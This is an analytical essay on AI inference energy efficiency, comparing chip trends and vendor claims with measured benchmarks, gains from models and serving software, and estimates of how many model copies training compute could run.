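The figure is slightly lower for whole installations. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit FLOP/s by the peak power of the data centre, including cooling. This ratio rose 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), so the same computation took about 25% less energy each year. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because cooling and power delivery were already fairly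 efficient and improved by less than 5% a year.

Epoch's estimate of 40% a year lies inside that interval, so the two estimates agree reasonably well. Over five years, efficiency would rise 4.3-fold at 34% a year and 5.4-fold at 40%. If energy per token fell by the same factors, the illustrative gigawatt with 3.3 million running instances could support 14 to 18 million instances of the same model five years later.

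Neither trend measures energy per token, though. Pilz and colleagues use theoretical peak speeds. They often had to estimate a site's power from its chips, and they assumed that the chips' share of the computers' power stayed fixed, so their trend can't show whether networks and ordinary processors improved as fast as the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips use only about 40% of a data centre's power, so halving their energy use would cut the site's total by about 20% if everything else stayed the same. However, a 16-bit measure can understate progress because it leaves out the gains from moving to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

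AI 2027 assumes slower gains than either trend. It puts the B200 at 1.47 times the H100's energy efficiency, because the B200 does 2.5 times the arithmetic on 1.7 times the power. It assumes a further gain of about 25% for Rubin, which brings the total to 1.81 times. The forecast has the H100 in widest use in 2023–2024 and Rubin in 2027–2028. Over those four years, a 1.81-fold gain is 16% a year, while the trend that Pilz and colleagues found would give a 3.2-fold gain. The forecast's stated assumption is an Epoch trend of 26% a year, which matches Epoch AI's older estimate of a doubling every three years, but its Rubin figure is lower than that trend would give. An estimate of the AI workforce that uses 1.81 is therefore probably conservative about the hardware.

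### Measured gains and advertised gains

In the University of Michigan study, Chung and colleagues compared the B200 and H100 on real inference work. They found the setup on each chip that used the least energy within each of three limits on the median delay between tokens (50, 100 and 250 milliseconds). The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons. Its median saving was 35%, which means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule, close to AI 2027's figure of 1.47.

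The B200 used anywhere from 82% less energy than the H100 to 53% more. The biggest saving came on a reasoning task with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The H100 used less energy mainly under the 50-millisecond limit. In one such case, two H100s sharing a 30-billion-parameter model could serve 128 requests within the limit, while a single B200 could serve 64. For image generation, the B200's median saving was 15%.

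Nvidia (2026) advertises far larger gains, with the GB300 NVL72 delivering up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models. Throughput per megawatt is the inverse of energy per token, so the GB300 NVL72 would use as little as a fiftieth of the energy per token. The claimed gain varies a lot by model. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 10 times for Kimi K2.6 and up to 20 times for GLM 5.1. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia figures of up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80 times for Kimi K3.

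These claims and the Michigan result can all be true. Much of the difference comes from the speed at which Nvidia makes the comparison. Faster output for each user requires smaller batches, so a system near its top speed can serve very few users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system can serve 1,000 users per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, but only 8 at 100 tokens per second. A new system can serve 3,000 and 400 users per megawatt at those speeds. It is 3 times as efficient at the slower speed and 50 times as efficient at the faster one, so "up to 50 times" is accurate. The Michigan limits correspond to 4, 10 and 20 tokens per second, while Nvidia's 80-fold figure for Kimi K3 applies at around 215.

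The efficiency gain from newer chips also depends on model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, have 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, so the model has to run across several servers. The links between servers are slower, which leaves these Hopper chips idle much of the time. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes, enough for the weights and many KV caches. The Michigan study tested smaller models on one to eight chips, mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, so its results reflect little of the benefit from racks and 4-bit arithmetic.

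Newer chips also get more software tuning than older ones. Nvidia reports that software updates alone cut Blackwell's cost per token by up to a factor of five within two months of launch. Quilici and colleagues say that Hopper runs Kimi K3 poorly partly because neither Nvidia nor the developers of vLLM have concentrated on tuning software for Hopper. Some of the 80-fold gain may therefore come from Hopper's lack of tuning rather than from better hardware.

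Independent tests support gains well above 1.5 for large models. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real programming-agent sessions of up to 200 turns. It measures the most agents a system can serve while three-quarters of requests reach a set speed and nearly all get a prompt first token. Nvidia reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 server.

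This is better evidence than a vendor's own test, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and warns that the H200 setup may have more room to improve. The benchmark also counts only the power used by the AI chips and their memory. It leaves out networking equipment, and a rack needs a lot of it.

In SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, which Nvidia cites for several of its claims, the gap between chips depends heavily on load. In the August 2026 results, which measure output per dollar rather than per watt, Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro when serving few users. With many users, the H200 ran out of memory and fell far behind. On MiniMax M3, a smaller model with 432 billion parameters, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more output per dollar than racks.

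MLPerf, the industry's shared set of speed tests, is less useful for tracking energy efficiency. *MLPerf Power* (2024) cites a 32-fold rise in performance on one test since 2018, but a faster system may also use more power. The benchmark in that paper does measure power, though Chung and colleagues note that it covers only a few models and tasks.

For counting AI workers, the Michigan figure seems too low and the 50-fold figure too high. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic's largest models are about the size of Kimi K3, so leading companies probably gain much more than 1.5-fold from GB300 racks. But they also have strong reasons to tune the older chips they own, and they can run background work at speeds where Hopper is still efficient. A reasonable guess for large models is a gain of around 10-fold over Hopper, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

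### Rubin, TPUs and specialised chips

Results for Rubin vary in the same way. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) reported that early engineering samples of Rubin running DeepSeek R1 gave 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 racks. Both racks have 72 chips, so the gain didn't come from joining more of them. The gap would have been larger if the GB200 had run its early software from 2025. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, measured 10 times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on Blackwell.

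In August 2026, Nvidia reported an even higher figure for Rubin, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on SemiAnalysis' agent workload, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review the results. Nvidia compared the chips at 160 tokens per second per user. According to Digital Citizen, Blackwell reached less than 180 in this test and Rubin about 280, so Nvidia chose a speed near the top of Blackwell's range. The 5.4-fold result is the safest of the three to rely on, and it is still over four times the gain that AI 2027 assumed between the B200 and Rubin.

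Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also advertises power-management software that lets an operator install up to 40% more chips on the same supply of power. The software uses power that the operator would otherwise hold in reserve, so it doesn't necessarily lower the energy per token.

There is less evidence on Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis' August tests covered only Nvidia and AMD chips, with TPU tests due later in the year. A custom design doesn't guarantee a large lead in arithmetic per watt. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, Meta's custom MTIA chip was the most efficient, at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100.

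Specialised inference chips address the bandwidth problem more directly by keeping data in SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the processor. AI 2027 lists the bandwidth of Cerebras' WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times the H100's. But the WSE-3 has only 44 gigabytes of memory, roughly half as much as an H100, and Kimi K3's weights alone would fill more than 30 of them. Nvidia pairs Rubin with a separate inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news service, relays Nvidia's claim that the pair delivers 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. There is at least as much reason for caution about this figure as about the 30-fold one.

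### Physical limits

The best-known limit on computing efficiency is the Landauer bound, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Reading one bit from an H100's memory takes about 12 picojoules, four billion times as much, so the bound is little help in predicting how efficient chips will be over the next few decades.

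A more useful limit comes from how engineers build chips today. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors, could improve. One estimate used the energy lost in a chip's wires, and the other added up the main energy uses in a processor designed purely for efficiency. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. The limit already assumes 4-bit numbers, so switching to 4 bits would not add to it. Tokens per joule would rise as much only if memory and links improved too.

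If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain from 2023 would take until about 2039. At 34% a year, it would take until about 2041. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu aimed only to estimate the limit to within a factor of ten. At 40% a year, chips would reach a 20-fold limit around 2032 and a 2,000-fold limit around 2046.

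## How fast models and serving software are cutting energy per token

Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but better models and serving software have sometimes cut energy per token many times faster. Estimates of the gains from models and software range from a few tens of percent to more than tenfold a year, largely because analysts hold different things constant.

### Three meanings of efficiency

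Energy per token of a given model changes when an operator runs it on better software or chips. Energy for a fixed ability is the least energy any model needs to reach a given standard, such as a score on a science exam. Energy per frontier task is the energy the best models at any given time use to finish the work people give them, and that work gets longer and harder each year.

These three quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one year's best model answers a physics question in 1,000 tokens at 4 joules each, or 4,000 joules. Better software then halves that model's energy per token. A year later, a small new model answers the same question in 1,000 tokens at 0.2 joules each, or 200 joules. That year's best model uses 2 joules per token, but people give it programming jobs that take 20,000 tokens, or 40,000 joules. Energy per token has halved,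 energy for a fixed ability has fallen 20-fold, and energy per frontier task has risen tenfold.

### Changes to the model

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. The small model has fewer weights to read and leaves more memory free, so a chip can serve more requests at once. Google made its Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Oviedo and colleagues report that these performed about as well as models three to five times their size. Distillation lowers the energy needed for a given level of ability, but the large model still uses as much energy per token as before.

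Elsworth and colleagues say mixture-of-experts designs cut computation and data movement 10- to 100-fold. Measured energy savings are smaller, such as 3.6-fold in the University of Michigan comparison.

Other changes reduce the work of relating each token to the earlier text. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and a compressed KV cache stores a shorter version of their keys and values. DeepSeek-V4, which is designed for contexts of a million tokens, combines the two. According to *Position*, it needs about 27% of the FLOP per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed and about 10% of the KV cache. An agent with a long history would benefit much more from this than a chatbot answering a short question.

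Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. *Position* collects energy figures for models with about 65 billion parameters on H100s:

| Version of the model | Batch size | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, ordinary KV cache | 8 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit, ordinary KV cache | 8 | 1.2 |
| Compressed KV cache | 24 | 1.1 |
| 4-bit, compressed KV cache (projected) | 24 | 0.35 |

The first three rows come from separate studies with different software, so they show only the rough size of each gain. The model with the compressed cache ran with three times the batch size, which could explain nearly all of its saving, but the saving is still real because a smaller cache makes room for a larger batch. The threefold gain from 4-bit numbers is less certain, because in the Michigan tests 8-bit numbers saved no energy in batches this small.

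### Changes to the serving software

In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the predictions that match its own output, so reading its weights once can yield several tokens. The method works best when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. In very large batches they are already busy, and checking wrong predictions wastes energy.

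Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate machines. This lets them choose the best chips and batch size for each stage, since arithmetic usually limits prefill and memory usually limits decode.

Oviedo and colleagues gathered gains for these and other methods from published work:

| Method | Reported gain | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 5 to 10 times | Energy |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, on an H100 | 1.4 to 2.4 times | Tokens per second |
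| Better serving of mixture-of-experts models | 1.3 to 8 times | Speed |
| Compressing and managing the KV cache | 2 to 15 times | Throughput and speed |
| Speculative decoding | 2 to 3 times | Tokens per second |
| Separate machines for prefill and decode | 1.4 to 2.3 times | Tokens per second |
| Sending easy queries to cheaper models | 2 to 4 times | Cost |

Most of these gains are in speed rather than energy. A chip that produces twice as many tokens per second uses half the energy per token only if its power draw stays the same, and busier chips usually draw more power.

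Reusing cached input matters most for agents. At the rates Cho and colleagues measured, the median request in SemiAnalysis's programming sessions would use about 400 joules with most of its input cached. Without caching, processing all 142,000 input tokens would take about 900 joules, bringing the whole request to about 1,200. Caching cuts the energy of such a request about threefold, but saves almost none on a short first question to a chatbot.

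### Which gains multiply

Multiplying every gain in the table would give an absurdly large total, because many of the methods save the same energy.

Suppose a token takes 1 joule: 0.5 for its share of the weights and static power, 0.4 for the cache and 0.1 for arithmetic. Compressing the cache tenfold lowers the total to 0.64 joules. If the freed memory lets the operator double the batch, the total falls to 0.39 joules, so these two changes reinforce each other. Storing the compressed cache in half as many bits would then save only 0.02 joules, compared with 0.2 joules if the cache had not been compressed.

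Speculative decoding similarly overlaps with batching, since both get more tokens from each reading of the weights. Gains are more likely to multiply when the methods behind them affect different parts of the calculation. A more efficient chip lowers the energy of most operations, whatever the software. Shorter reasoning lowers the number of tokens rather than the energy per token. Oviedo and colleagues cite methods that shorten reasoning by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy, and this saving would largely multiply with a lower energy per token.

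### Google's 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median text prompt to the Gemini app fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Those two factors multiply to about 32, which is nearly the whole reduction. But the paper also lists Google's custom chips among the causes, so the factor of 23 may include some hardware gains.

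The figure is not a like-for-like comparison, because Google changed the models behind the app during the year and people may have changed what they asked. The paper doesn't give the typical length of prompts or answers at either date, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from lower energy per token.

Google's way of calculating the median can also exaggerate a change, because the result depends on which model served the middle prompt. Suppose a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.2. If the large model serves 60% of prompts, the reported median is 5 watt-hours. If its share falls to 40%, the median drops 25-fold, to 0.2, although neither model has changed. The mean falls by only 31%, from 3.08 to 2.12 watt-hours. Nobody outside Google knows whether such a shift happened, but moving users from large models to small ones was part of its strategy.

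The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies about 8 watt-hours per median prompt in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's much-criticised estimate for ChatGPT. Google may have eliminated a lot of waste that year, which it can't do again. The 33-fold figure is good evidence that a large service can cut its energy per prompt very quickly, but it would be a mistake to assume the same rate will continue.

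### The savings Microsoft expects

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that operators could cut energy per query by a further factor of 8 to 20. Their baseline is a large model running on H100s that already uses 8-bit numbers, batching and a KV cache. They count only methods that some services already use or that are nearly ready for use, and they expect wide adoption within the next generation of hardware or models.

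| Area of improvement | Range of gains | Median ordinary query with this improvement alone | Cautious combination | Optimistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh | 1.5 | 2 |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh | 2 | 2.5 |
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh | 2.5 | 4 |
| All three | | | about 8 | 20 |

The baseline query uses 0.31 watt-hours. Excluding hardware gains, the combined methods cut energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. The researchers reject the 125-fold gain found by multiplying the tops of the three ranges, because the methods overlap and involve trade-offs.

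This forecast combines separate results, and nobody has tested all the changes together on one service. The researchers say its size is consistent with Google's 33-fold fall, but this is fairly weak support because Google started from a much higher figure and had already made many of the same changes. A company that already uses distilled models and separate prefill machines has less than the full 8- to 20-fold improvement left to gain.

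### The cost of a fixed score

Companies rarely publish energy data, so most evidence on the energy needed for a fixed level of ability comes from prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on games.

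Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A version of OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents per question. They calculate this as a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average. Costs usually fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at around 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

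Other studies have also found declines, but at very different rates. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that the price per token of models that reached various scores fell 9- to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

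*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimated decline, based on list prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising ability of the models on sale, Zhu found that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Nearly all of that decline came from new models launching at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed.

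A fall of 40% a year is only 1.7-fold, compared with Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score and count the tokens it needs, while Zhu's main index tracks the price per token across the whole range of models, from cheap to expensive. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but had token counts from only one date and for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu says these data can't test the 13-fold result. Roodman and Bye's approach is more relevant to AI workers, who could run on the cheapest model that does the job.

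Both approaches rely on benchmark scores, but models with the same score may not be equally capable. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make a small new model look more capable than it is. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of nine benchmarks. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but it made the estimated fall in price considerably smaller under two of the three statistical methods.

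Small models that run at home offer some evidence that doesn't depend on prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. An ability that first needed a server can therefore run on a single card fairly soon afterwards. But a card that serves one person can't batch requests, so it may still use more energy per token than a much larger model in a busy data centre.

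### Prices as a guide to energy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of inference. An H100 draws about 1,000 watts, including its share of the data centre's power, so it uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, electricity is 4% of the rent. Halving the price of electricity would lower the cost of a token by about 2%.

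Token prices are still a partial guide to energy per token, because both depend on how many tokens a chip produces. If better software doubles a chip's output while its power stays the same, cost per token and energy per token both halve. Halving the chip's rent would also halve cost per token, but it wouldn't change energy per token.

Profit margins are another reason price changes may not match changes in energy use. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a model first reaches a new level of performance, until competition removes it. The loss of that premium could explain part of the very fast early fall in prices, independent of energy use. Prices can also drop below cost while investors cover a company's losses.

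Recent price cuts may not reflect gains in efficiency. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from the spending-management company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and early September 2026. Zhu's index of list prices, adjusted for ability, did not fall between January and July. Discounts or a switch to cheaper models could explain the difference. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the three largest AI companies changing prices within weeks of one another that summer, which suggests competition more than a sudden gain in efficiency. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, adds that no single token price covers all activity.

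*Position* seems right to treat price differences as a reason to study energy rather than a measure of it. The energy needed for a fixed level of ability is probably falling several-fold a year, but by less than 13-fold. The 4.7-fold price fall for performance levels that are two years old is a better guide, because early price premiums have mostly gone by then, though it still includes the effects of cheaper chips and continuing competition.

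### Longer tasks at the frontier

Energy per frontier task has not fallen the way energy per token has, because the best models write far more tokens than they used to. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models rose roughly exponentially while token prices fell, and that about half of the progress on GPQA was associated with higher spending on inference. In Oviedo and colleagues' study, long reasoning queries use 13 times as much energy as ordinary ones.

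A small share of long queries can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if 10% of a billion daily queries became long ones, daily energy use would rise from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times would bring it back down to 0.8. The researchers also warn of a rebound effect, in which cheaper queries lead people to make more and longer ones. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending, which includes more than inference, as growing 4-fold a year.

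Published work gives no reliable yearly growth rate for tokens per task, but two studies can illustrate a rough one. Ordinary chat answers in Oviedo and colleagues' model have a median of 300 output tokens. The single programming agent that Cho and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote an average of 16,800 per task, 56 times as many. If typical frontier work shifted from such chat answers to such programming tasks over three years, tokens per task grew almost 4-fold a year.

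For the efficiency gains, take 1.4-fold a year from chips. Microsoft's estimate of 5 to 10 times from models and software would be 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year if it took two years to arrive, so take 2.5. Then:

**yearly gain in tasks per joule = chip gain × software gain / growth in tokens per task**

With 4-fold growth in tokens, the result is 1.4 × 2.5 / 4 = 0.875. Energy per token falls 3.5-fold, but energy per task rises by 14%. The outcome depends heavily on the growth in tokens:

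| Yearly growth in tokens per task | Energy per task after one year (start = 1) | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 2-fold | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 4-fold | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| 8-fold | 2.3 | 12 |

The top row covers work that stays the same, such as answering a fixed set of science questions. The 4-fold row is closer to the recent frontier, but a programming job is much more work than a chat answer, so a task can use more energy in total and still use less per unit of useful work.

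In the first section, a gigawatt supported 3.6 million human-equivalent workers at 8 million tokens per workday. With a 3.5-fold yearly gain in energy efficiency, the same gigawatt would support 12.6 million workers a year later if tokens per workday stayed the same, but only about 3.2 million if tokens per workday grew 4-fold.

The example may overstate the gain for the most capable models. Part of the software gain comes from replacing large models with small ones, while developers of the best models often use efficiency gains to make them bigger. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6. The gains from chips and software can also overlap, since 4-bit arithmetic needs both a chip that supports it and a model that still works well at that precision. Nvidia's measured tokens per watt already include some of the software gain, so an estimate that uses them for the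 chip gain and then multiplies by the full software gain counts some of it twice.

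## How many copies the training computers could run

Better chips and software raise the number of AI workers over months and years. A newly trained model can raise it much faster, because the computers that trained the model can start running it the day training ends. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer already has the machines and electricity to run a great many copies.

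### Why the model's size cancels out

During training, a model predicts each token of the training text, and the software then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust every weight. The prediction takes the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter, and the backward pass takes about 4. For a model with N active parameters and D tokens of training text:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

If training lasts T seconds, the computers do 6ND / T FLOP per second. Running the finished model takes 2N FLOP per token, so the same computers could produce:

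**tokens per second = (6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T**

The result, 3D / T, doesn't depend on the model's size, because doubling the parameters doubles both the number of computers needed to finish training in the same time and the work needed to write each token afterwards. Dividing 3D / T by r, the speed of one instance, gives the number of instances that could run at once. The formula relies on the optimistic assumption that the chips do as much useful work per second when running the model as when training it.

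*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson estimated that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Davidson then estimated the model's size using the Chinchilla rule, which says that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. That gives 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

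Each token then takes 10^12 FLOP, so the computers could produce 3 million tokens per second. The short formula, 30 trillion divided by 9.9 million seconds, also gives 3 million. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks, and got 300,000 copies.

Davidson assumed that each later model would have ten times the parameters of the one before it and train on ten times the data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, so finishing in the same time would require 100 times the computing power. Generating each token would take only ten times as much computation, so the training computers could run ten times as many copies at each step, reaching 3 million after one step and 30 million after two.

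The same reasoning works for any amount of training compute. If C is the training compute and k is the number of training tokens per parameter, then D = √(kC / 6), and:

**running instances = 3 × √(k × C / 6) / (T × r)**

With k, T and r fixed, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute.

### Larger estimates

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes a bolder version of the argument, aiming to show that AI systems no smarter than people could still rival humanity in numbers. It assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run, figures adapted from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a reference point. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running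 for a year each.

That is a total amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. If training had lasted 100 days, the same computers could run more than a billion copies at once. This is far above Davidson's result because running the AI takes so little compute relative to training it. At 10 tokens per second, 10^16 seconds of running is 10^17 tokens. By the 3D rule, a language model would need about 33 quadrillion training tokens to have the same ratio of training compute to compute per token, over 3,000 times what Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

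Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers would be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards run them at ten times human speed or more. According to *Counting AGIs*, he expected better algorithms to keep the cost of a token flat as models improved, because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also assumed a human pace of 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's figure, and counted the chips that companies would have for inference.

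In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei repeats a definition of powerful AI from a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the clusters projected for about 2027. The newer essay compares the result to a country of 50 million people. Neither the definition nor the comparison includes the cost of running one instance.

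The 3D / T formula gives a rough test of Amodei's claim. At Aschenbrenner's human pace, a million instances working at ten times human speed would produce about 17 million tokens per second. The computers that trained a model for 100 days on 48 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of data, could run that many instances. At Davidson's pace and 100 times human speed, a million instances would need a model trained on almost 3 quadrillion tokens. The low end of the claim is therefore plausible, but the high end would require either much less compute per token or many more computers than training used.

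### From thousands to billions

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many AGIs could run when the first one appears. The post defines an AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can do, without supervision. It uses Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training run each year and assumes that training lasts 100 days. The projected run for 2030 is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 9,000 times GPT-4's, and the computers running it would do 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

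The post then tries several assumptions about how much compute it takes to run one AGI, and the table shows its results for 2030. The token-based rows use a human pace of 13.3 tokens per second, which comes from treating Davidson's figure as words instead of tokens.

| Method | Assumed cost of running an AGI | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of training to inference, from GPT-3 | Cost per token rises as fast as training compute | 7,800 |
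| Output per chip | Cost per token is 100 times GPT-4's | 20 million |
| Human brain | 10^15 FLOP per second for each AGI | 22 million |
| Flat cost | Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

Nearly all of the range comes from how the extra training compute is divided between a bigger model and more data. GPT-3's training took 900 billion times as many FLOP as generating one token. This ratio is training compute divided by 2N, which equals 3D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Holding the ratio fixed therefore means keeping the training data at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Using 2 × 10^29 FLOP on that much data would require a model with about 100 quadrillion parameters. Nobody would build such a model, and the post calls this its least appealing method.

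The flat-cost method errs in the other direction. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI was serving about 9 million tokens per second and multiplies this by the growth in training compute. If the model stayed the same size, the training data would have to grow 9,000-fold, as much as the compute. Better algorithms could limit the compute needed per token without so much data. But according to the post, an algorithm that saves compute equally in training and inference mostly makes AGI arrive earlier, with a smaller training run. The number of copies rises only if inference efficiency improves faster than training efficiency.

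Davidson's assumption lies between these two, with parameters and data both growing about 95-fold. With 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter and 100 days, the square-root formula gives about 21 million AGIs at the same human pace. That is very close to the results of the chip and brain methods, but the chip method also assumes that the model grows 100-fold, so its agreement isn't independent.

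The chip method multiplies 102 million H100-equivalents by 2.56 tokens per second each. The chip count matches the central projection in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which gives a range of 20 million to 400 million. Across that range, the answer would vary from about 4 million AGIs to 77 million. The central projection also belongs to a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, over four times what the post says power would allow in 2030. If power is the tighter limit, about 4 million AGIs would fit the post's other assumptions better. However, the post also notes that an H100 reaches only about 15% of its theoretical limit in inference and that later chips might reach 50%, which would raise the estimate from 20 million AGIs to 65 million.

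A final adjustment is for what the post calls capability per token. A model with a value of 0.1 needs ten tokens where a person would need one. The post's table correctly makes the population smaller as this value falls, but its formula puts capability per token in the denominator, where a less capable model would give a larger population. At a value of 0.1 and human reading speed, the chip method's 49.5 million AGIs should fall to 4.95 million, as in the table, while the formula as written would give 495 million. The correct version is:

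**AGIs = compute × capability per token / inference compute per AGI**

The post also writes training compute as 2ND instead of 6ND. This doesn't affect its main results, but a reader who copied the equation would get Davidson's example wrong. At 20 tokens per parameter, they would calculate that 3 × 10^25 FLOP trains a model with 870 billion parameters, and that about 170,000 copies could run.

The post's averages are less useful than the results of its separate methods. The mean across all methods and years is 2.8 billion AGIs, but it falls to 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest figures. Because the figures differ by a factor of a million, the mean depends mostly on the largest few, which come from the flat-cost method.

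### The sum for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is one of the few large models with public figures for both training and serving. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, an export version of the H100. The formula divides three times the training tokens, or 44.4 trillion, by 4.7 million seconds. The result is 9.5 million tokens per second, enough to run 950,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson's figure for GPT-4, which used about nine times as much training compute, was a third of that number of copies.

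DeepSeek later published a day of serving data from February 2025. An average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, generated 168 billion output tokens that day for users of V3 and R1, which are the same size. At that rate, 2,048 chips would generate 2.2 million output tokens per second. That is enough for 220,000 copies at 10 tokens per second, less than a quarter of the formula's estimate.

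Much of the gap comes from reading. The servers also processed 266 billion input tokens that were not in the cache. With those included, 2,048 chips would have handled about 5.7 million tokens per second, 60% of what the formula gives. The remaining gap is about what one would expect from uneven demand and the low utilisation of decode. To correct for utilisation in general, multiply the number of copies by the ratio of the two rates:

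**corrected instances = 3D / (T × r) × (utilisation in inference / utilisation in training)**

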